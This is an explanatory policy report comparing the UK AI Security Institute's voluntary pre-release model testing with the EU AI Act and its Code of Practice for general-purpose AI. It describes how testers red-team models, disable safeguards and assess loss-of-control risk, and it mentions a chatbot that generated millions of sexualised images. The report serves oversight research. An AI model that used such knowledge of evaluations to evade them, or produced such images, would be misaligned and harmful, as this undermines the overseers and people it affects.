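# UK voluntary model testing and the EU's general-purpose AI rules: what a comparison can show

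## The two approaches and the companies subject to both

The United Kingdom and the European Union monitor the companies that build the most capable AI models in different ways. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models, often before their release, under agreements that a developer can decline. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and companies may sign a Code of Practice as a way to show that they comply. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and a few others deal with the UK and the EU at the same time, usually about the same model, because they sell one model worldwide.

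### The AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, from a taskforce that had started recruiting that summer. AISI gives its mission as "to equip governments with an empirical understanding of advanced AI". Its researchers set a model tasks in hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomous work and record how far it gets. They also attack developers' safeguards against misuse. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

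The body was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. UKTN's *UK government strikes deal with Anthropic to bring AI to public services* (2025) reported that the government changed the name at the same time as it announced a partnership with Anthropic. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle, then technology secretary, named both people who misuse AI models and the models themselves as sources of danger.

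Much of AISI's reputation rests on pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it. This differs from the tests developers run themselves before a launch and from those anyone can run once a product is on sale. AISI's dated list of posts shows that this work had begun by February 2024. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

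AISI is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand a model, delay a launch or fine anyone. Its access depends on what developers agree to. The phrase "voluntary, not legally binding" appears in three UK government documents from 2025: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December).

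### The models that the AI Act covers

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts those uses by risk. A separate part of the law covers the underlying models, however people use them.

Under Article 3 of the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. Models used only for research or prototyping before market release fall outside the definition. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video.

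The Act places extra duties on providers of a smaller group of models, those with systemic risk. The capabilities of these models match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and harm from them could spread widely, for instance to public health or security. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb for general-purpose models. A provider can argue that its model does not belong there, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. One advantage of counting compute is that a developer can do it before training ends, and providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model in this group.

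The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market, enforcement begins two years after the duties, which means August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator. AISI had been testing unreleased models for about eighteen months when the duties began.

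The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible for supervision. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers available since August 2026: to request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, impose fines, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The list does not include a test that a model must pass before it goes on sale. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported in October 2026 that the Commission can "require pre-release assessments", which is easy to misread as a licensing regime. The Act obliges providers of systemic-risk models to assess the risks themselves, but no EU official has to approve a launch.

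### The Code of Practice and the law behind it

Press coverage often treats the Code as the thing that binds companies. IT Pro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, written in mid-2025, told readers that new rules would arrive "through a voluntary Code of Practice" and that the Code would "enforce more robust guardrails". That has the relationship the wrong way round. The rules are in the Act, and they would apply in full if nobody had ever written a Code. (The same article warned of fines of up to 7% of turnover. That ceiling is for prohibited uses of AI, and the one for general-purpose models is 3%.)

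Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties it covers began. The transparency and copyright chapters offer any provider a way to meet its duties under Article 53 of the Act. The third chapter, Safety and Security, concerns only providers of systemic-risk models and their duties under Article 55.

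A company that signs the Code gains mostly convenience. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so a signatory can point to its adherence instead of building a case from scratch. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would with other methods.

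Refusing to sign breaks no rule, but a company that refuses has to show by other means that it meets the same duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites Commission guidelines under which signatories receive "increased trust", while non-signatories face more requests for information and have to supply more detail. So refusing may well mean more work for the company.

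### What "voluntary" and "binding" each cover

The British scheme is commonly called voluntary and the European one binding. These labels accurately describe whether a company has to take part, but they are a poor guide to what it has to hand over and leave out most of what happens when it refuses.

Developers can choose whether to work with AISI, but any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply with the Act, wherever it is based.

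The published text of an agreement can be a poor guide to the access a company gives AISI. Google DeepMind's memorandum promises "priority technical access" to its most advanced models, while the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda contain no terms on testing before release. Yet in 2025, AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credited Anthropic and OpenAI with "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

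Under the EU rules, the AI Office ordinarily receives mostly documents. Developers notify it that a model exists, and signatories send a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards. The AI Office can also demand access to the model itself, including its source code, but Christoph presents this as a later step for cases where the documents prove insufficient or the office's scientific panel raises an alert. A voluntary scheme can therefore give government scientists closer access to an unreleased model than a mandatory one does, for as long as the developer is willing.

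That willingness can run out quickly. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had held one back for the second time within a month. The choice may not have been entirely the companies' own. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) cites reports from that month that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them, though UK ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI would be able to test the latest generation after all. The UK had no legal remedy at any point, and when asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's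 technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The EU's duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for ignoring them until August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, applies the same limit to companies that ignore an information request or deny access to their models, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for these refusals. It is unclear how much the AI Office will use fines. The Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers the "first tool of choice", and it wrote before August 2026 that one important thing would not change.

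### Where each developer stands

The table shows where the main developers stood in late 2026. Its Code column follows the Commission's list of signatories as of September.

| Developer | Agreement with AISI | Code of Practice | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Memorandum (July 2025) on top of an existing partnership | Signed in full | Applies |
| Anthropic | Memorandum (February 2025) and a continuing research collaboration | Signed in full | Applies |
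| Google | Memorandum (December 2025), to run for 36 months | Signed in full | Applies |
| Microsoft | Partnership (May 2026) | Signed in full | Applies |
| Amazon | None announced; its cloud arm supports an AISI research fund | Signed in full | Applies |
| Mistral AI (France) | None announced | Signed in full | Applies |
| xAI (maker of Grok) | None announced | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | Applies; xAI must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means |
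| Meta | None announced | Refused | Applies; Meta must show compliance by other means |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek (China) | None announced; AISI has tested a DeepSeek model | Not signed | Applies to models they place on the EU market |

The entries under AISI are the least certain. "None announced" means that AISI had not reported a partnership with that company in its own posts up to late October 2026. AISI may still have had access to the company's models. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests.

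The agreements also differ in kind. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* says that its agreements with the British and American institutes include joint work to test its frontier models. Amazon's link is weaker. Computer Weekly lists Amazon Web Services among the backers of AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research and gives AISI no access to Amazon's models. xAI's only publicly known testing agreement with a government is with the United States. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported in May 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had signed with the US government's model-testing centre.

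The Code's membership is easier to check, though it has changed. Euronews (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign. In September 2026, the Commission's page listed 21 full signatories plus xAI, with no note on who had left or why.

The two well-known holdouts gave different reasons. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI was willing to accept the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions an "over-reach", according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta had still not signed in October 2026. That summer it did accept a separate EU code on labelling AI-made content, according to De Biase's *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (2026), so headlines about Meta signing "the EU code" may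 refer to that code rather than the one in the table.

Meta and the Chinese developers also release some models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. AISI can test these models without the developer's agreement, and in 2026 it published results on DeepSeek V4-Pro and on GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model. The AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some of the documentation duties in Article 53. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not extend to frontier models, because a model with systemic risk carries the full set of duties whatever its licence.

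## How the UK institute negotiates access and tests models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests only the new models it expects to match or beat the best ones already available. It uses training compute as a shortcut for identifying them, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's review of its first year, describes this approach and acknowledges that compute is an imperfect guide and could miss other risky models. The EU's AI Act also uses compute, but it sets a numerical threshold in law, while AISI can decide case by case.

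### What the developer agrees to

The first promises of access lacked detail. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to give AISI their latest models before release. By the following year, Politico was reporting that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models, and Computer Weekly noted that this worried the Commons science committee. After a promise of access, the two sides still have to negotiate details such as which version of the model the developer will hand over, in what state and for how long.

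The 2025 memoranda settled little of this in public, so the working terms are presumably in contracts or understandings that neither side has published. But outsiders can see what AISI asks for.

AISI wants both the version of each model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. It asks for the second version because refusals hide what a model can do. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, a tester cannot tell whether it could give a correct explanation, and anyone who later gets around the refusal will get whatever information the model can provide. AISI also asks to be able to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune the model, which means giving it extra training on a particular subject. It also wants to talk to the developer's own evaluators before and during the test and to see their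 internal results.

These are requests, and the public does not know how many each company grants. In some cases AISI clearly gets more access than ordinary customers. When it ran hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it switched off the companies' cyber classifiers (programs that detect and block hacking requests) and let the models use the internet, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

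Many recent models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which can help a tester understand why a model behaved as it did. AISI did not ask to see this reasoning in its first-year account, and the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda do not cover it.

### Running the test

AISI does most of its work before the model arrives. Developers often grant access shortly before a launch, so the team designs its experiments in advance and has senior staff review them. It writes down its methods, its scoring rules and the form the results will take, and even drafts the report. This practice, which scientists call preregistration, saves time and makes it harder for testers to change the question after they see the results. Testers don't fix the prompts and software tools in advance, because they have to adjust those to the model.

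AISI also keeps the existence of a test confidential. It uses one code name for the company and another for the exercise, and only people named on a list can see the material.

The testing then runs in up to three tiers, at least in the pilot scheme that AISI described:

| Tier | What AISI does | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
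| Standard | Tests tailored to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some work by human experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies with human volunteers | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. Testing a model that raised concerns in every tier could therefore take a month or more, which is a long time for a company about to launch a product.

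The automated tests include sets of questions on subjects such as chemistry. Another AI model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts, and AISI checks that model's marks against those of human experts. For hacking, AISI often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which an AI agent has to find a piece of information hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, a specialist works through the steps of a particular crime with the model, or starts from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and sees how far the model gets. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a free software framework that it built.

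None of this testing finds the upper limit of what a model can do. AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much from a model as a well-motivated attacker could. Part of the problem is the testing budget. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI advised readers to consider the computing budget behind any estimate of a model's hacking ability. A model that fails a test on a small budget may pass on a larger one, so a reassuring result from a low-budget test is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

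The amount of time AISI gets to test models is disputed. In July 2026, in evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard told AI minister Kanishka Narayan that AISI had only interim results from a compressed testing window for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and said that it gets a first look "well before deployment".

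Both could be right, since AISI may see an early version for weeks and the finished one for days. It has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one the developer will release. Nobody has settled how close the resemblance has to be, and a late change to a model's safeguards could make earlier results on those safeguards out of date.

### Who sees the results

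AISI aims to report to the developer before release, while there is still time to fix problems. The most useful findings are specific, such as an attack that gets past the safeguards or a type of harmful request that the model still answers. AISI does not reveal its full methods, and it wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. A developer that had the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or not, which would make the test worthless.

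AISI does not pass or fail models. It considers the science too immature to certify a model as safe. Narayan told the committee that Britain could not stop a release.

The public sees much less than the developer. Some findings appear in AISI's own posts, and others in the safety documents that developers publish with a new model. AISI's first-year account does not cover who decides what goes into either. Companies probably have some influence over publication, since AISI relies on them for access and handles their commercial secrets, but this is a guess. Narayan offered the committee further detail on AISI's evaluations, so the government holds more than it releases.

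Parliament has also had trouble getting answers directly from AISI. The chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

The next table sums up which parts of the arrangement outsiders can see.

| Part of the arrangement | Public | Not public |
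|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | AISI's general criterion | The full list of models in testing |
| Type of access | What AISI asks for, and the set-up of some tests | What each company has agreed to provide |
| Time | The planned length of each tier | In most cases, the days allowed for a particular model |
| Findings | Selected results | The full report to the developer |
| Control over publication | Nothing specific | Who has the final say |

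### Why companies take part

AISI works with the national security community, as a minister confirmed in a March 2026 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, and it can draw on what the intelligence services know about terrorists and hostile states. A developer can hire its own chemists and hackers, but it cannot easily hire people with that knowledge. For a company that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a weapon, this is probably the hardest part of AISI's service to replace.

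Companies also gain credibility from government testing, because a developer has an interest in finding its own model safe and a government tester does not share that interest. AISI presented this independence as a benefit to companies as well as to the public.

The prospect of binding rules gives companies that want to avoid them another reason to keep the voluntary scheme working. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain could introduce such rules if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. It is hard to know how much this matters in practice, since companies have little to gain from admitting it.

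Commercial ties with the British government also give companies a reason to cooperate with testing. Anthropic's memorandum came with a plan to bring AI into public services, and in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to £200 million in model credits to a new government biosecurity lab. These ties make it harder to tell why companies cooperate, and they mean that the state is testing companies it depends on for other things.

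### Why companies hold back

Testing takes time and exposes commercial secrets, and both problems are worst just before a launch, when AISI most wants access. A developer's home government can also object, so a company willing to work with AISI may still have to refuse. The White House reportedly objected in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the resulting interruption at 17 days and concluded that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

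Giving testers access also creates a risk of leaks. A helpful-only model with its filters off is the most useful version for both testers and thieves, and anyone who stole a login to it would have a system that refuses very little. AISI acknowledged that evaluators' work might also produce systems more dangerous than the ones they started with.

The most systematic treatment of this trade-off is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and divides access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model prompts and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the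 numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and the development documents.

The access AISI wants does not fit neatly on this scale. Turning off a model's safeguards does not let testers see inside it, but it lets them learn far more from even simple prompting. It also makes prompting more dangerous if someone misuses it.

The RUSI researchers identified seven security risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering with it, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. They built a matrix of these risks against six types of access, from simple queries up to the model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. They gave each combination an indicative severity rating so that a developer and an evaluator can match precautions to the access a test needs. The precautions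 include giving testers no more access than the task requires and ending it on a set date. AISI's code names and restricted lists follow similar principles.

The exercise is meant to resolve a standoff in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators cannot do their jobs properly as a result. The approach is sensible, with two caveats. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The study also covered only private evaluators and independent researchers, not government bodies. A state institute may guard secrets better than a small non-profit, but to an American company the UK institute is part of a foreign government, and the matrix was not designed to weigh that.

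### Money and staff

In October 2026 the British government promised AISI an additional £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Budget confirmed the sum a few days later, as part of a package of around £600 million. The Budget also included £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

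AISI's extra £120 million is a lot for a testing body but very little next to what the companies spend. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* put Anthropic's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, and AISI's extra money, worth about $160 million, is a little over 1% of that. AISI does not need to match a developer's budget, since testing a model costs far less than building one. But thorough tests are getting more expensive, and part of the new money may only cover the increase.

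Staff may be the tighter limit. After its first year, AISI described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world, but it recruits from the same pool as the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that it has attracted leading technical people despite paying less than the private sector. They called these people its most critical asset and warned against spreading them too thinly, for instance by making AISI a funder of research. Any new law requiring companies to submit models would create more work for the same specialists.

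### Should testing be compulsory?

The government once intended to go further than it has. While AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. They also planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

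By July 2025 the government's tone had changed. When asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that close collaboration with AI labs was "the best way to proceed".

Narayan gave the fullest defence of the voluntary system in his July 2026 evidence. He argued that the outcome is what matters, and that British scientists see the most powerful models before the public does. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained such early access through a statute. He said Britain had obtained it from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI because AISI was good at its job, and he saw no reason to replace a method that worked with one that might not. He did not rule out putting the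 system into law later.

The argument is weakest where it claims that expertise secures access. Less than three months later the White House intervened, and AISI's expertise did not prevent the interruption. It is unclear whether a statute would have helped. It would have left OpenAI and Anthropic caught between two governments. Britain's main leverage over an American company is the threat of excluding it from the British market, and ministers would have had to decide whether they were prepared to do that. Narayan conceded that these companies' absence from Britain limits what policy can achieve.

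Other critics complain that the scheme misses too much. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026). The case illustrates the gaps that a scheme leaves when companies can choose whether to join and officials choose what to look for. It is a poor test of AISI's methods, since AISI has announced no agreement with xAI and concentrates on dangers such as weapons and hacking.

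Parliament's committees have moved towards legislation. In February 2026 Narayan took questions on pre-deployment testing for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In September the committee, which is made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator ("Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks"). The same month the MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

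The most detailed proposal came on 18 November 2026 in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee, which had questioned Narayan in July under a shorter name, praised AISI but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of a statutory power to access models.

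The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a launch. AISI would supply the technical evidence. One advantage of this split is that companies could keep talking frankly to AISI's scientists, who would have no power to punish them, although companies might be less frank if they knew that the regulator would receive AISI's findings.

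Any such law would have to define what companies must submit. eWeek pointed out that lawmakers would need to choose between the underlying model alone and an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. The choice matters because the same model can be much more dangerous once it can act on other computers.

Ministers have also moved towards legislation, though not as far. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said on 12 October, the day he announced that AISI had regained access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the government plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that there was "no new regulatory power,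 no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the reporting rules might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not to AI companies.

By December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had taken up the subject. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out four principles he wants other countries to accept during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. He also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models, though they remain free to decline the offer.

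## What EU law and the Code of Practice require

In the EU, a company decides for itself whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. The EU does not license models, but the AI Office reviews the documents the company sends.

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act sets out the developer's duties in a few general paragraphs. For companies that have signed the Code of Practice, most of the deadlines and practical detail come from its 40-page Safety and Security chapter.

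### The duties in the Act

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give this to the AI Office on request. The provider must also tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

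Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It made many changes, including a new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, but the Commission's consolidated text marks none in Article 53 or in the articles on the Commission's powers over model providers.

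Much of what the EU requires depends on when a company places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. A company may do this even if it offers the model only through its own chatbot. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains when a model built into its provider's own product counts as placed on the market. Its *General FAQ* also covers models used in internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others or that affect people's rights in the EU.

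Under this rule, a company that launches a model in the United States before the EU need not report on it to the AI Office until the model reaches the EU, which could be weeks later. If a company uses a model only for its own research, the model may never count as placed on the market, even if it is the company's most capable. The Code partly covers this case because signatories also commit to managing risks during development and internal use, but its main reporting deadline still depends on the market release.

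### Notification and the safety framework

A provider's first deadline can fall before training has finished. Article 52 of the Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes the compute threshold, or once the provider knows that it will (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, text as of March 2026). Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notification could arrive months before release.

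The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and carries no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. If the Commission finds too little support for the argument, the full set of duties applies. The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk if the provider failed to notify it, or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models.

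The notification shows that the model has passed the threshold and need not include much else. The company's safety framework describes how it handles risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires a signatory to confirm its framework, meaning that its own management has approved it, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The signatory must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so the office receives the framework about a week before release at the latest.

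The framework must define measurable tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company describes the safeguards it would need for each tier. It also estimates when it will build a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, a forecast that regulators rarely get from the companies they supervise.

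The company also has to say whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. On a plain reading, this would cover a signatory that lets advice from British officials affect a launch.

The framework covers all of the company's models, so an established developer will usually be updating an existing framework. The company must review the framework at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if an event such as a serious incident casts doubt on it.

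### How the company assesses the risks

Signatories have to examine four risks for every model the chapter covers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions.

The first three named risks are close to what AISI tests for in Britain. Providers must also look for other risks, and the Code gives examples of areas to consider, from public mental health and privacy to the concentration of power.

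For each risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

The Code is more demanding about the tests. Testers must try to draw out at least as much from the model as the relevant attackers could, which may mean giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning. They should also have enough time, and the Code treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most risks and methods. AISI planned one to two weeks for a standard test in its pilot scheme.

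The company must also test whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to break them, and it must protect the model from theft. The attackers it must plan for include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, starting with no access to the company. This security commitment does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model for free.

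The company then compares the results with its own criteria, adding a safety margin for the limits of its tests. If the risks are unacceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it, or add safeguards and assess it again. The Code therefore contains a rule for stopping a release, but the company writes and applies the criteria. The AI Office can challenge both the criteria and how they were applied, but only on the basis of what it has received by then.

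### Outside evaluators

In addition to its own testing, a signatory must normally bring in independent evaluators before releasing a model. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, proper information security and a commitment to protect commercial secrets. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. They are entitled to the same kind of access, information and time as the company's own testers, and they decide whether to publish their findings.

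That definition does not exclude government bodies, so a company could presumably use a test by AISI to meet this commitment, although the chapter does not say so. The chapter lists the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, as a possible source of information on risks if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose. The UK belongs to the network.

One of the two exceptions lets a company skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one of its own earlier models. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. A flagship that clearly beats its predecessors should not qualify, but a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model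 could. Exempting such models seems reasonable, since requiring a full outside evaluation of every minor product would use up evaluators' time.

The other exception is for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This gap is more worrying because, as Christoph wrote in May 2026, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. If that continues, a company could release its most capable model without an outside test and still be following the Code.

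In either case the company has to justify its choice to the AI Office.

### The Model Report and release day

The company puts that justification in its Model Report, along with almost everything else the AI Office will learn about the model. The report describes how the company built the model and how it expects people to use it. It gives the company's reasons for thinking the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It covers every relevant evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. It also includes outside evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality allows. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

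A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It cannot redact the report unless national security law requires it to. That exception could matter a good deal for American companies, because the US government is most likely to restrict findings on weapons and hacking.

To help a company launch on time, the Code lets it send the full report up to 15 business days after this deadline if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must then supply an interim report without delay. This covers its reasons for going ahead and any changes the model brings to the wider risk landscape, but not the full test results.

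The table shows what the AI Office can expect to have when a signatory's model goes on sale.

| Item | On release day |
|---|---|
| Notification | Yes, often months earlier |
| Safety framework | Yes, from about a week before at the latest |
| The company's reasons for releasing the model | Yes, in the full or interim report |
| Full test results, samples and description of safeguards | Only if the company has not used the 15-day delay |
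| Outside evaluators' reports | With the full report, if there are any |
| Detailed description of the model's architecture | Only on request |
| Access to the model beyond what customers get | Only if the Commission has formally asked for it, or the company has offered it |

The Code does not set a waiting period between the report and the launch. A company can submit hundreds of pages in the morning and release the model to the public that afternoon, so the AI Office would be reviewing the report while people are already using the model.

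The public gets less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out anything commercially sensitive.

### Monitoring and incidents

After release, the company must monitor how people use the model, for example through user feedback, rewards for finding security flaws, or checks of public forums and known malware. It must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

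These evaluators get protections that outsiders cannot see in AISI's arrangements. The company must publish its criteria for choosing them. It must not train its models on their tests without permission, and it must not retaliate if they publish criticism, as long as they follow some basic rules of conduct. In most cases it can delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Because this access is for monitoring after release, it may come too late to change the launch.

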